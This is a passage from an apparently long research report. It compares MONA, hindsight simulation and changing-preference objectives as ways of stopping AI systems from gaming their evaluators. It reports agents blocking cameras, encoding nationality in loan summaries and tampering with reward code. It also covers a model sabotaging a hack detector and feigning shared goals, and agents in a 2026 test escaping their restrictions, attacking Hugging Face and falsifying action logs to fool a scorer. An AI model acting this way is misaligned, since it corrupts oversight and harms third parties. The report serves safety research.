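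These agents used exact calculation, but the researchers also trained neural networks on the task. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from the data they released, without repeating the full training. The ordinary agent hacked in 91.5% of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7%, while the MONA agent hacked in 0% and did the task as intended in 99.9%. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training with an agent that always blocked the camera, and the agent unlearned the habit. This suggests that MONA works by changing which behavior gets rewarded in training, and not just because the agent never happens to try the hack.

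All of this approval came from a policy that already did the task as intended, which a real developer wouldn't have. Heath therefore tried learned approval. One classifier estimated the probability that a step belonged to an intended run, another the probability that it belonged to a hacking run, and the approval was the difference between the two. The best of these agents never hacked, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time.

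Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. As he points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Longer training could make the agent more capable or bring the hacking back, so the result is still weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

Farquhar and colleagues designed all three tasks to make hacking easy to find. They also built a fourth, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions and could both profit by taking turns to win at low prices. Under ordinary training, the agents explored such deals but never settled on them, so the researchers couldn't use the task to test whether MONA would have prevented them.

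### Approval from playing out the episode

Asking someone to forecast the value of every step takes a lot of work. Farquhar and colleagues used the loan task to test a shortcut, which is to finish the episode automatically and use the result as the approval.

1. The agent wrote a summary of the application.
2. A frozen model read the summary and accepted or rejected the application.
3. The score for that decision became the approval for the summary.
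4. Training credited the summary with this approval and nothing later.

The training was still myopic. The agent couldn't coordinate with itself across steps because the frozen model made the later decisions, and the frozen model couldn't learn a code. Yet the agent quickly learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary, which influenced the frozen model's decision. When the researchers changed the nationality on an application, the decisions changed too. This did not happen when the approval came from a model that only read and rated the summary.

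The scoring explains the difference. If the summary carries no trace of nationality, the frozen model can average at most 0.4. If the summary sounds positive for applicants labelled "accept" and doubtful for the rest, the average can approach 1. The frozen model only has to be more likely to approve an application that sounds promising, even if it doesn't know that nationality matters or that the summary contains it. The shortcut immediately rewarded the summary for a gain of up to 0.6 from the later decision.

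In the causal influence diagram, a path now runs from the summary through the frozen model's decision to the approval, so the agent has an incentive to control that decision. Shortening the horizon can't remove this path, because the approval makes the outcome part of the current step's reward.

Farquhar and colleagues describe the result as the return of multi-step reward hacking. The label is debatable, since the agent completes its own part in one step, and their appendix calls a similar trick by the ordinary agent a single-step hack. But under either label, an early action earned credit by changing the conditions for a later decision, and MONA is supposed to leave that kind of influence unrewarded.

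They rank ways of producing approval roughly from safest to least safe.

| Source of the approval | What the agent could still exploit |
|---|---|
| The evaluator imagines finishing the task herself | Her mistakes about which steps would help her |
| She judges how useful the step is if the agent continues | Her mistakes about the step |
| She asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | Hacks that the forecaster foresees but doesn't report |
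| She finishes the task in a simulator and scores the result | Nudges that lead her to complete a hack unknowingly |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task in the real world | Everything that ordinary training rewards |

The MONA paper expects the evaluator's own judgment of a step to be the right basis for approval in many cases, because it is easier to recognize a useful step than to think of one. Its main experiments used this kind of approval.

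### Forecasts or outcomes

Liang and colleagues show evaluators the outcome because an assistant can influence a forecast, whereas Farquhar and colleagues withhold it because an agent can exploit the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues cite the hindsight work as a way to address sycophancy, and present the loan experiment with the frozen model as an example of how hindsight feedback can fail. Liang and colleagues do not cite MONA.

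Liang and colleagues want to prevent influence on beliefs within a conversation, while Farquhar and colleagues want to prevent multi-step influence. Each method would reward the behavior that the other was designed to stop.

| Behavior | If the evaluator forecasts | If the outcome sets the score |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a customer that a 4K television has 8K | Rewarded if she believes it | Penalized once she learns the truth |
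| Putting nationality into the tone of a loan summary | Earns nothing extra | Rewarded because more decisions match the labels |

The experiments are compatible because their outcome measures differ in quality. In the shop, the outcome is whether the customer got the feature she needed, which is what the developers want. In the loan task, the outcome is whether the decision matches a label, but the developers also want the decision to ignore nationality. An outcome score can expose a lie about the television, but it rewards a biased loan decision that matches the label.

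In the loan task, as in hindsight simulation, the agent couldn't change how a given decision was scored, so it raised its score by steering the decision. Steering worked in the television example because the simulator overrated the television. In the loan task, every decision was scored correctly against its label, but steering still worked because the labels left out something the developers care about.

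Both groups concede part of the problem. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA cannot solve sycophancy and that developers should combine it with *scalable oversight*, meaning methods that help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. In the comments on their post, Rohin Shah also recommended letting the evaluator of a computer-using agent see the immediate result of each action, but not what follows later. That small amount of hindsight would have exposed the false bookings in the 2024 chatbot experiment, if the evaluator had seen the booking tool's error. Liang and colleagues say that a simple simulation may not capture cause and effect in long, multi-stage processes, which will need simulations that adapt to the situation.

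A direct comparison would need a task that allows both kinds of influence. For example, a shopping assistant could write the checklist that a customer will use to inspect her purchase, then recommend a product whose specifications only the assistant can see. It could cheat by writing a checklist that any product would pass, or by lying about the product. Researchers could train four versions, one for each combination of rating the checklist and the recommendation by forecast or by outcome, without passing rewards back between steps. They would compare all four using the full specifications, which they would not use to set training rewards.

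If both groups are right, rating by forecast would reward lies about the product, while rating by outcome would reward easy checklists. The best version would rate the checklist by forecast and the recommendation by outcome. Researchers should also test a forecaster who has help checking the specifications, since Farquhar and colleagues rely on such help to catch lies.

### An evaluator who foresees the result but not the method

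A forecast can also make the rating depend on an imagined outcome, even if nobody plays out the episode. Filan raised a 2020 objection by the AI researcher Richard Ngo that an evaluator approves a step by imagining where it leads, and can be wrong about whether that result is good. In Ngo's example, an AI writes the first paragraph of a book. The evaluator foresees a book that will sell well and approves, without realizing that it will be propaganda.

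Lindner agreed that a harmful long-term plan could be the best-scoring policy under MONA. He thought training was unlikely to find it, because training improves a system by small changes, and the first moves towards such a plan would usually look strange to the evaluator.

Filan replied with a story in which small changes are enough. An AI that designs chemicals happens to produce one that makes people slightly woozy and content. The evaluator predicts that she would like it after taking it, so she approves of it now. A slightly stronger version would get more approval, and training continues in that direction. Lindner did not object to the logic but questioned how often something like it would happen.

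They agreed that the danger arises when the evaluator can predict a high rating but can't tell that the agent will get it by a bad method. If she doesn't foresee the rating, she has no reason to approve the step, and if she foresees both the rating and the method, she will disapprove. A prediction market can put her in this position, because traders may bet on a high score without explaining where it will come from. An agent can also do this by handing its task to a company or a program, because she may know that the company will meet its target but not how.

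### Hacks that fit within one step

Lindner told Filan that ordinary RLHF is already close to MONA, because developers usually train chatbots on ratings of single replies. MONA therefore adds little protection for such chatbots. It is mainly useful for agents that take many actions before anyone sees the result.

An agent trained with MONA can still cheat within a step. In the programming experiment, it sometimes wrote code that recognized each test and printed the expected answer, which the researchers discouraged with the length penalty. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such hacks are easier to find because a single step gives the agent fewer ways to mislead people and less time to reach situations that nobody understands. They call this a pragmatic argument, and it depends on how much the agent can do in one step.

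Developers have to choose how much the system does in each step. They might stop a research agent every hour to judge whether its approach is sensible, rather than let it work for a day and then judge its report. Lindner suggested using the longest step in which the system can't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't recover from. Steps could be longer if evaluators had better tools, but they would need to be shorter for a more capable system.

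Honest mistakes by the evaluator may matter less. In the comments on Farquhar and colleagues' post, a reader worried that MONA would produce actions that look good to the evaluator but don't get anything done. Shah gave the example of an agent that is booking a restaurant table when its evaluator carelessly approves a click on "Menu". The evaluator can see what has happened so far, so she will probably approve going back and then clicking "Book". The agent would be inefficient but not useless. This correction works only if the evaluator can see the mistake at the next step.

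### Good strategies that nobody foresees

The limit on harmful plans also applies to good ones. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with "Move 37", which the AI system AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought it was a mistake and later recognized it as brilliant. An evaluator who rated moves by forecast might have trained AlphaGo not to play it.

An agent trained with MONA can still outperform its evaluator. Suppose the approval for each step is the score that an expert could expect to reach if she took over from there. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained perfectly on this approval scores at least as high as the expert. At every step, it picks the action that would be best if she did the rest, so it never does worse than letting her choose. Sometimes it does better, which an agent that only imitated her couldn't do.

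They also prove that MONA produces an optimal policy if the approval comes from an optimal policy. "Optimal" here means earning the most reward from the task, even if that reward is flawed. In the camera task, the agent earns the most reward by blocking the camera, and perfect forecasts of that reward would have taught it to do so. The researchers avoided this by calculating the approval from the reward they intended. The theorem shows that MONA need not limit performance, but the approval that makes it fully competitive with ordinary training would also teach the agent to hack the reward.

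How much performance MONA gives up in practice is an open question. Filan, who follows computer Go closely, doubted that Move 37 was a good example, because Lee Sedol and the commentators took it seriously once they saw it. He said some of AI's other discoveries in Go make sense to people only after they look about ten moves ahead. He proposed training a Go program using a strong amateur's estimates of each position as the approval, then measuring how far the program surpassed the amateur. Lindner liked the idea and compared it to his experience of recognizing excellent research proposals that he couldn't have written himself.

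### When to use it

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could still detect reward hacking and fix it before it did catastrophic harm, so MONA wasn't worth the loss of performance. They advised developers to improve their monitoring first. When a commenter on the post asked why companies weren't already using the method if it worked, Shah declined to speculate about the companies, but noted that there was little serious reward hacking at the time and that MONA often lowers the reward developers can observe.

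They made an exception for cases where developers can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all. They warn that training against a weak monitor is like treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because only behavior the monitor can't detect survives. Wong and colleagues' experiments with monitors support the warning, but the models in those experiments cheated within a single answer, and MONA would not have removed the incentive to do so.

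## Which of a person's changing preferences should do the judging

MONA trains each step on an evaluator's present judgment, while hindsight simulation trains on her later judgment. If the system changes what she wants in between, the two judgments can differ on what counts as a good result, and developers have to decide which to use. Alice, for example, ended up satisfied with the fast food she had once told her assistant to refuse.

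Carroll and colleagues, whose 2024 paper introduced Alice, built a mathematical model of such cases and compared eight ways of choosing which preferences to judge by. They found a flaw in each. Some reward influence that people would object to, and others favor a system that does almost nothing.

### A reward function that changes

Their model is the *Dynamic Reward Markov decision process* (DR-MDP), written

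$$M = \langle \mathcal S, \Theta, \mathcal A, \mathcal T, R_\theta \rangle$$

The states $\mathcal S$ and actions $\mathcal A$ are those of an ordinary MDP. $\Theta$ is the set of *cognitive states* the person could be in. A cognitive state $\theta$ covers everything in her that affects how she rates an action, including her preferences, beliefs and mood. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The transition rule $\mathcal T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ describes how an action changes both the world and the person.

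In a DR-MDP, the best policy according to one cognitive state can be terrible according to another. Carroll and colleagues call a problem *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach.

When Bob encounters conspiracy theories, it is unclear what the system should do. At each step it can either expose him to them, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his original self.

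| Who is rating | Doing nothing | Exposing Bob to conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original self | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Each version of Bob also has a preference about how the system should treat the other. His original self wants it never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe them, while his conspiracy-theorist self wants it always to show them, even if he stops believing.

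### Eight candidates

Here $R_\theta(t)$ is the rating that cognitive state $\theta$ gives to step $t$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is a policy of doing nothing. In the table, $\xi^\theta$ is the sequence of cognitive states the person goes through.

| Objective | What the system maximizes, on average | Who judges step $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)$ | The person as she is at that step |
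| Final reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}(t)$ | The person as she is at the end |
| Initial reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(t)$ | The person as she was at the start |
| Natural-shift reward | $\sum_t \sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(t)$ | The person as she would have been by then without the system |
| Constrained real-time reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)$, using only policies with $P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) = P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$ | The person as she is at that step, if the system hasn't changed her |
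| Myopic reward | $R_{\theta_t}(t)$ | The person as she is at that step, ignoring later steps |
| Privileged reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta^*}(t)$ | One version of her that the developers choose |
| ParetoUD | No single sum; the policy must be at least as good as $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ for every $\theta$ | Every version of her that some policy could produce |

Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive to influence someone if every optimal policy changes how that person's cognitive states develop, compared with inaction. This definition is broader than that of an instrumental control incentive because it also covers influence that is only a side effect.

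### Adding up ratings as they come

Real-time reward favors converting Bob into a conspiracy theorist over any horizon longer than two steps, because his ratings after conversion outweigh his original self's objection. Over three steps, exposure totals 100 points and doing nothing totals 30. Real-time reward is still appealing, because the person living through a moment seems the right one to judge it.

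Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a person with two cognitive states, where the change is predictable and permanent. If her average rating after the change can exceed the best average available without it, the change yields more total real-time reward when the horizon is long enough. Her objections beforehand subtract a fixed number of points, which a long enough run of higher ratings outweighs.

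Real-time reward can favor an action that every version of a person rates below the alternative. Suppose someone's original self rates inaction 5 and influence 0, and her influenced self rates them 25 and 20. Both selves prefer inaction by 5 points, but real-time reward favors influence at every step except the last, because the influenced self rates both actions higher.

A defender of real-time reward could reply that if Bob's ratings are accurate, he is better off as a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes his two selves rate on the same scale and that their ratings can be added up over time, both of which philosophers and economists dispute. Letting the original Bob object more strongly as the horizon grows wouldn't help either, because the conspiracy theorist could raise his own ratings in response, and neither would have a reason to stop.

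### The last self or the first

The case for final reward is that people understand their lives better in retrospect, but the system can change the preferences they will have when they look back. If it exposes Bob to conspiracy theories just once, he is already a conspiracy theorist when he rates that step, and he gives it 100. Final reward therefore favors converting him even over a single step, while real-time reward favors it only over three or more.

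Initial reward avoids this by using Bob's original preferences to judge every step, so the system leaves him alone. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns his preferences, it keeps him one, and if he changes his mind, it exposes him to conspiracy theories again. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Relearning his preferences from time to time may not help, because if the system has kept him in one state of mind, he will probably say he wants to stay there.

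They also describe a therapy chatbot that learns what its user, Charlie, wants while he still endorses his unhealthy habits of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those habits, although he might have come to question them without it.

Maximizing initial reward can also lead someone to lose the preferences it serves, as in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but does nothing about it. If his assistant motivates him, he becomes a poet and hates it, rating each further step at −10. By his original standards, the best policy is to make him a poet and keep encouraging him indefinitely. Carroll and colleagues think it undesirable to keep someone permanently miserable for a goal he no longer has, though a defender of the policy could point out that Derek accepted the unhappiness in advance.

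### Who the person would have become anyway

Natural-shift reward accounts for how people change without the system's influence. Charlie's chatbot would judge its replies by the preferences he would have developed on his own. If he would have outgrown his habits of thought, the chatbot would stop encouraging them.

Natural-shift reward also fails in Derek's case. Without the assistant he would have gone on dreaming of poetry, so every step is evaluated by the preferences he has as a dreamer, and the assistant pushes him into poetry. Using this objective also means giving up on helping people become better judges than they would have become on their own.

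Constrained real-time reward permits only policies that leave a person's cognitive states developing as they would have anyway, so it forbids the push. That solves Derek's case, but the constraint is very restrictive. Cognitive states include beliefs, so the constraint, read literally, would stop an assistant from correcting a user's mistake if the correction changed how she rated anything. In most of the paper's examples, it permits only doing nothing.

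### Looking only one step ahead

Myopic reward prevents the system from converting Bob, since the gains come too late to count. In the paper's clickbait example, however, looking only one step ahead gives the system an incentive to show clickbait. A user rates a clickbait article higher than ordinary news the first time she sees one, but it leaves her disillusioned with the recommendations, and she rates later ones lower. A system that counts those later ratings shows her news, at least until the final step, when there are no later ratings to lose.

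According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They warn that a longer horizon could make other kinds of influence worthwhile, such as getting users addicted, which takes too many steps for a myopic system to discover.

It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. Suppose a recommender always picks the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session, and its developers keep retraining its predictions on the resulting sessions. Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining leads to the same policy as long-horizon reinforcement learning, even though the recommender makes one choice at a time and never plans ahead. MONA has the same weakness when developers calculate the approval from how the episode ends.

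### One ideal judge, or all of them

Developers could instead pick one version of the person and let her judge everything. Some proposals use an ideal version, such as the person she would be if she knew more and thought faster. Developers can't ask that person for a rating, so they would have to guess it. Choosing a version who exists doesn't guarantee a good result either, because if they choose the Derek who dreams of poetry, the assistant makes him a poet.

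Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, doesn't pick a version. A policy $\pi$ is *unambiguously desirable* (the "UD") if every cognitive state expects at least as much reward from it as from inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

From the policies that meet this condition, ParetoUD selects one for which no alternative in the set is better for one cognitive state without being worse for another. It never compares the scores a person gives in one state with those they give in another, so scoring everything highly in one state gives that state no advantage.

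This allows some influence over a person's preferences. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career they took up, but in either case would agree with the present Taylor that staying undecided is the worst outcome. The assistant may therefore encourage either career.

Few real choices are likely to have such agreement, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that ParetoUD often permits only inaction. One reason is that the condition covers every cognitive state that some policy could produce, even those that only manipulation would bring about. Suppose an assistant could teach Bob to check his sources. He would welcome this now, but the conspiracy theorist he could become would hate it. ParetoUD would therefore rule out the lessons, even if nobody ever exposed Bob to a conspiracy theory.

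The next table shows the policy each objective favors in three of the examples. Bob starts as his original self, and the horizon is at least three steps except under myopic reward.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Convert him | Leave him alone | News, then clickbait at the last step |
| Final | Convert him | Encourage him until the last step | News |
| Initial | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Clickbait |
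| Natural-shift | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Clickbait |
| Constrained | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |
| Myopic | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Clickbait until she is disillusioned |
| Privileged | Depends on the version chosen | Depends on the version chosen | Depends on the version chosen |
| ParetoUD | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |

Final reward produces the strangest plan for Derek. The assistant keeps him writing poetry until the last step and then stops doing so, apparently so that his old ambition returns in time for him to approve of his years as a poet.

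The constrained objective and ParetoUD do best in the table, but most of its examples involve influence that seems bad. Another example in the paper has the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100. Once energized, she rates it at 100 and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired.

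Many people would leave Bob alone but nudge Diana. No formula that uses only the states, actions and ratings can do both, because these are identical in the two cases. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might include whatever distinguishes Diana from Bob, but doubt that developers could capture every such difference in practice. Developers therefore need information about how a change came about, or a moral judgment about it, that the ratings don't contain and that refining the eight objectives can't supply.

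### Which judge each design relies on

Carroll and colleagues compare recommenders trained by long-horizon reinforcement learning to their real-time reward objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. They say standard RLHF for chatbots resembles final reward if each word counts as a step, since people rate a reply after reading all of it. If each reply counts as a step, it resembles myopic reward.

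They also link initial reward to systems that judge future situations by today's reward function. Path-specific objectives and the 2022 penalty on preference shifts correspond to natural-shift reward, because both compare a person with who she would have been under some baseline.

These matches are approximate. They assume, for example, that the system can tell a person's cognitive state from the situation and that people in the same cognitive state change in the same way. If these assumptions fail, training on many people's feedback in effect makes an arbitrary, unchosen mixture of those people the privileged judge.

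The 2022 penalty matches even less closely, because its combined score also includes the user's present and initial ratings. A path-specific objective comes closer to initial reward if developers hold opinions at a recorded value instead of forecasting them.

The 2024 paper appeared before hindsight simulation and MONA, so placing them in its scheme is an inference. Hindsight simulation resembles final reward because the person rating the advice has already heard it and acted on it. If the advice influenced her in a way she now endorses, it counts as good advice. In the television experiments, only the customers' information changed, and a later judge is usually better informed.

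A DR-MDP puts beliefs and preferences into the same $\theta$, so it doesn't distinguish a change in one from a change in the other. Carroll and colleagues mention that developers could model beliefs separately and rate each step as the person would if her beliefs were correct. For hindsight simulation, this suggests showing the outcome to someone with the customer's original tastes, who would then know that the television was only 4K and would still want 8K.

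Under MONA, if the evaluator is also the person the system affects, she may judge different steps by different preferences. An assistant that Derek trained this way might push him into poetry because he approves, let him quit once he hates it, and start pushing him again if his ambition returned. MONA removes the incentive to change the evaluator's preferences, but the system's actions can still change them as a side effect.

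Decoupled approval also uses the evaluator's current judgment, but its mathematics defines the right answer by her idealized preferences before any manipulation, which is a privileged reward. Scoring a counterfactual oracle on a share price doesn't require anyone's preferences, though people still use their preferences to decide which questions to ask and what to do with the answers.

### When influence is the purpose

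Some systems exist to change people. A tutor that left a student's interests and standards unchanged would be a poor one, and people go to therapy to think differently. Kanwal and Tran add that schools, public health campaigns and other institutions deliberately shape what people want, for example by discouraging smoking. An objective that permits only inaction also fails for these purposes.

Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that an AI assistant might make acceptable compromises without being optimal by any single standard. People help friends and children as they change, in ways that others find acceptable, without a theory of whose preferences count. Societies also hold elections, even though theorists have proved that no voting rule satisfies every reasonable requirement.

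The comparison with a friend is limited because a friend usually isn't trained on millions of conversations to get higher ratings, and she can notice that something has gone wrong even if the person she is helping hasn't complained. Carroll and colleagues note that companies will build real systems under commercial pressure that often conflicts with users' interests. They conclude that developers must either accept a very cautious system or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk getting it wrong.

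### Legitimate and illegitimate change

Philosophers faced the same choice before AI developers did. Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* gives the example of someone deciding whether to become a parent, who expects that having a child would change her values. She could decide by her current values or by those she would have as a parent, which could lead to different decisions.

As Carroll and colleagues summarize the literature, Parfit thought that nobody can evaluate a life from outside time, because every evaluation is made at a particular moment. He discussed a theory on which a person should act on her present aims, which is close to initial reward. L. A. Paul argued that choices that change the self have no rational basis. Richard Pettigrew disagrees and proposes choosing by a weighted average of what a person's different selves want. Carroll and colleagues consider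 this progress, but they don't see how anyone would choose the weights. A person who chose new weights at every decision might keep abandoning her plans.

A related debate concerns *nudges*, attempts by institutions to steer people's choices. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterward that it left them better off. Converting Bob would pass that test. Pettigrew objects that a manipulated person may approve of the manipulation, and proposes that people should approve of a nudge both before and after it. Carroll and colleagues describe unambiguous desirability as a generalization of his test. It protects Bob and also Derek, who would approve only beforehand, but Diana's trainer fails it.

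The researcher Nora Ammann focuses on how a person's preferences change rather than on the verdict they produce. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, she argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Reward lock-in is a failure of the second kind, and a developer worried only about manipulation would miss it. On her view, if Diana can reflect on what is happening to her and Bob can't, the trainer's nudges might be legitimate and Bob's conversion illegitimate, even though their ratings match.

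That still leaves hard cases. Alice might have freely and carefully decided to tell her assistant to ignore her later requests. She might also have changed her mind about food for good reasons of her own. The assistant may block a legitimate change if it obeys the first request, or reward a change that it caused itself if it obeys the second.

Changes in a person's preferences are easier to deal with when they come from learning. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that if a person's preferences change only because she finds out more about what she wants, an assistant can aim for her informed preferences. But people's preferences also change through drift, or because they decide to become someone different, and then the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones.

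Even without any influence from an AI, it can be hard to tell whether a change in someone's preferences is an improvement. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people whose answers to moral questions shift over time. If a person's later answers reflect better-formed views, a system should follow them. If she has merely stopped considering all the information in front of her, the system should perhaps keep to her earlier answers.

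Kanwal and Tran, replying directly to the 2024 paper, object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction, as its inventors had conceded. They propose constraints on how a system may change someone. One is *reflective endorsement*. If $\tau$ is everything that happened and $\theta_T$ the person's preferences at the end, it requires

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau; \theta_T) \le \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

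where $D_{\text{refl}}$ measures how much she would then prefer some readily available alternative, and $\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$ is the most dissatisfaction allowed. This puts the final self back in charge, so Bob's conversion could satisfy it. Kanwal and Tran combine it with limits on how far a system may shift people's preferences, and in cases like Bob's those limits would have to provide all the protection.

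Another constraint, *inner coherence*, limits the conflict between a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values. When Alice craves fast food but values her health, an assistant could reduce the conflict by helping her find healthy meals she enjoys. Kanwal and Tran want systems to bring people's choices into line with their deeper commitments. But their formula measures only the amount of conflict, so the assistant could satisfy the constraint just as well by persuading Alice to stop caring about her health.

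## Whether removing the training incentive removes the behaviour

Even if developers choose the right judge and fully protect her feedback, they have determined only what training rewards. The trained model might still influence its evaluators, either because it learned the habit elsewhere or because it pursues high scores in general.

The designers concede that removing the incentive may not remove the behaviour. Uesato and colleagues leave open how the trained system will generalize to new situations. Farquhar and colleagues say in the MONA paper that their method "just removes the incentive from RL" to carry out multi-step hacks. They add that if developers succeed in giving a model a "character", it may pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning didn't directly encourage.

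### How influence could carry over

The worry depends on a model going through several kinds of training, only some of which protect the feedback.

1. In one part of its training, influence pays. For example, flattering users raises their ratings, or overwriting a test earns full marks.
2. Training reinforces whatever in the model produced the high score. That could be a narrow habit, such as overwriting one type of test, or a general aim, such as finding out how a task is scored and scoring well. Both fit the training results.
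3. In another part, a protected design makes good work the only way to score well. A model with the general aim therefore does good work there, and training has no reason to replace the aim.
4. Later, the model encounters an evaluator it can influence, or one that it appears able to influence. The general aim now favours influence, even if nobody is training the model any more.

The third step raises a difficulty for these designs, because the better they protect the feedback, the less they distinguish a model that aims to help from one that aims to score well. Training on short-term rewards also doesn't rule out a long-term aim. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models learn to predict one piece of text at a time and still produce coherent paragraphs.

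A plain habit can also survive. Suppose a model flatters the user with probability $p$, and the evaluator's uncorrupted rating of a flattering reply is $\Delta$ points below her rating of a plain one. Under the decoupled policy-gradient algorithm, the average push away from flattery is proportional to

$$p(1-p)\,\Delta$$

If she likes both replies equally, $\Delta$ is zero and training doesn't change the habit. If she prefers the plain reply, training weakens the habit, but only slowly if the habit is already rare. At $p$ = 0.1%, the push is about 250 times weaker than at 50%. Situations that never come up in training provide no direct push, so any improvement there has to come from what the model learned in other situations.

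### Experiments in which cheating spread

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained an Anthropic language model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly blatant cheating. An early task rewarded agreeing with a user's politics, and a later one rewarded altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then tested the model on a task it had never trained on, where it could edit the code that calculated its reward.

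The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of those it also changed the tests that would have revealed the edit. A model trained only to be helpful never edited its reward in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have done so about 137 times.

The researchers also tried retraining the model not to cheat on the early tasks. This reduced reward tampering but did not eliminate it, so correcting a habit after the model has learned it may work less well than never rewarding it. The result is now old, the rates of tampering were tiny, and the researchers had arranged the tasks so that each form of cheating led towards the next. The experiment shows that cheating on early tasks can carry over to reward tampering, but it provides little evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary training.

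Later work found similar effects with much milder cheating. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and some smaller models on more than a thousand examples of harmless cheating in tasks such as writing poems and simple functions. When the models could choose their grader, they tended to prefer less knowledgeable ones, although the examples had not taught them to choose graders. Because the models learned by copying examples, the result doesn't establish that reinforcement learning would have the same effect.

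*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study published in November 2025, used reinforcement learning on real tasks. The researchers started with a model that had only been pretrained on text. They told it about ways to cheat on coding tasks, through additional documents or a prompt, and then trained it on some of Anthropic's own coding environments where those methods worked. As expected, the model learned to cheat. It also began to behave badly in ways that the coding tasks had never rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and pretending to share its developers' goals.

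In a test that bears directly on evaluators, the researchers asked the model to help write a program for detecting reward hacking, and it tried to sabotage the program in 12% of trials. A weaker detector would have made later cheating harder to catch, but the model gained nothing in training from the sabotage.

The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training on chat conversations. Afterwards, it behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent. A developer who protected the feedback in conversations from the model's influence could face the same problem if the model had already learned to cheat at coding.

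The study also tested remedies. Preventing the model from cheating worked, as did more varied safety training. A less intuitive remedy was *inoculation prompting*, or telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated on more than 99% of the coding tasks, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The reward for cheating was the same with and without the prompt, so the reward alone can't explain how far the misbehaviour spread. The spread also depended on what the model learned about the meaning of its behaviour.

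These results don't transfer directly to the designs in this report, because the researchers taught the model how to cheat, chose environments where it could, and didn't use decoupled approval or MONA in any of the training. The results do suggest that a small amount of unprotected training could affect a model's behaviour well outside the tasks used in that training.

### The Hugging Face incident

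In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but many got around both restrictions, and some broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two of the AI evaluation organisation's staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack.

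Some of the test's tasks appear to be impossible. The agents had found a way to produce the right answers without solving them. But they had also read the benchmark's paper, and so expected that a scorer would also read the record of each agent's actions and reject an answer obtained the wrong way. They therefore looked for ways to mislead that scorer (belief influence, in this reference's terms) or tamper with the grading (signal tampering).

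METR judges that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" rather than by a desire to steal answers. It used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven showed an interest in the scorer, which was the main motive for about 60. About 30 were mainly looking for solutions or for records of other agents' attempts. The investigators did not check these classifications carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives more weight to the search for answers, calling it a primary driver of the incident.

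At least 20% of the agents in METR's dataset expressed a clear interest in altering the records of their actions, and about 7% falsified some entries. All the falsified entries METR found were small tests. In the reasoning METR reviewed, the agents always aimed to fool the automated scorer, not people.

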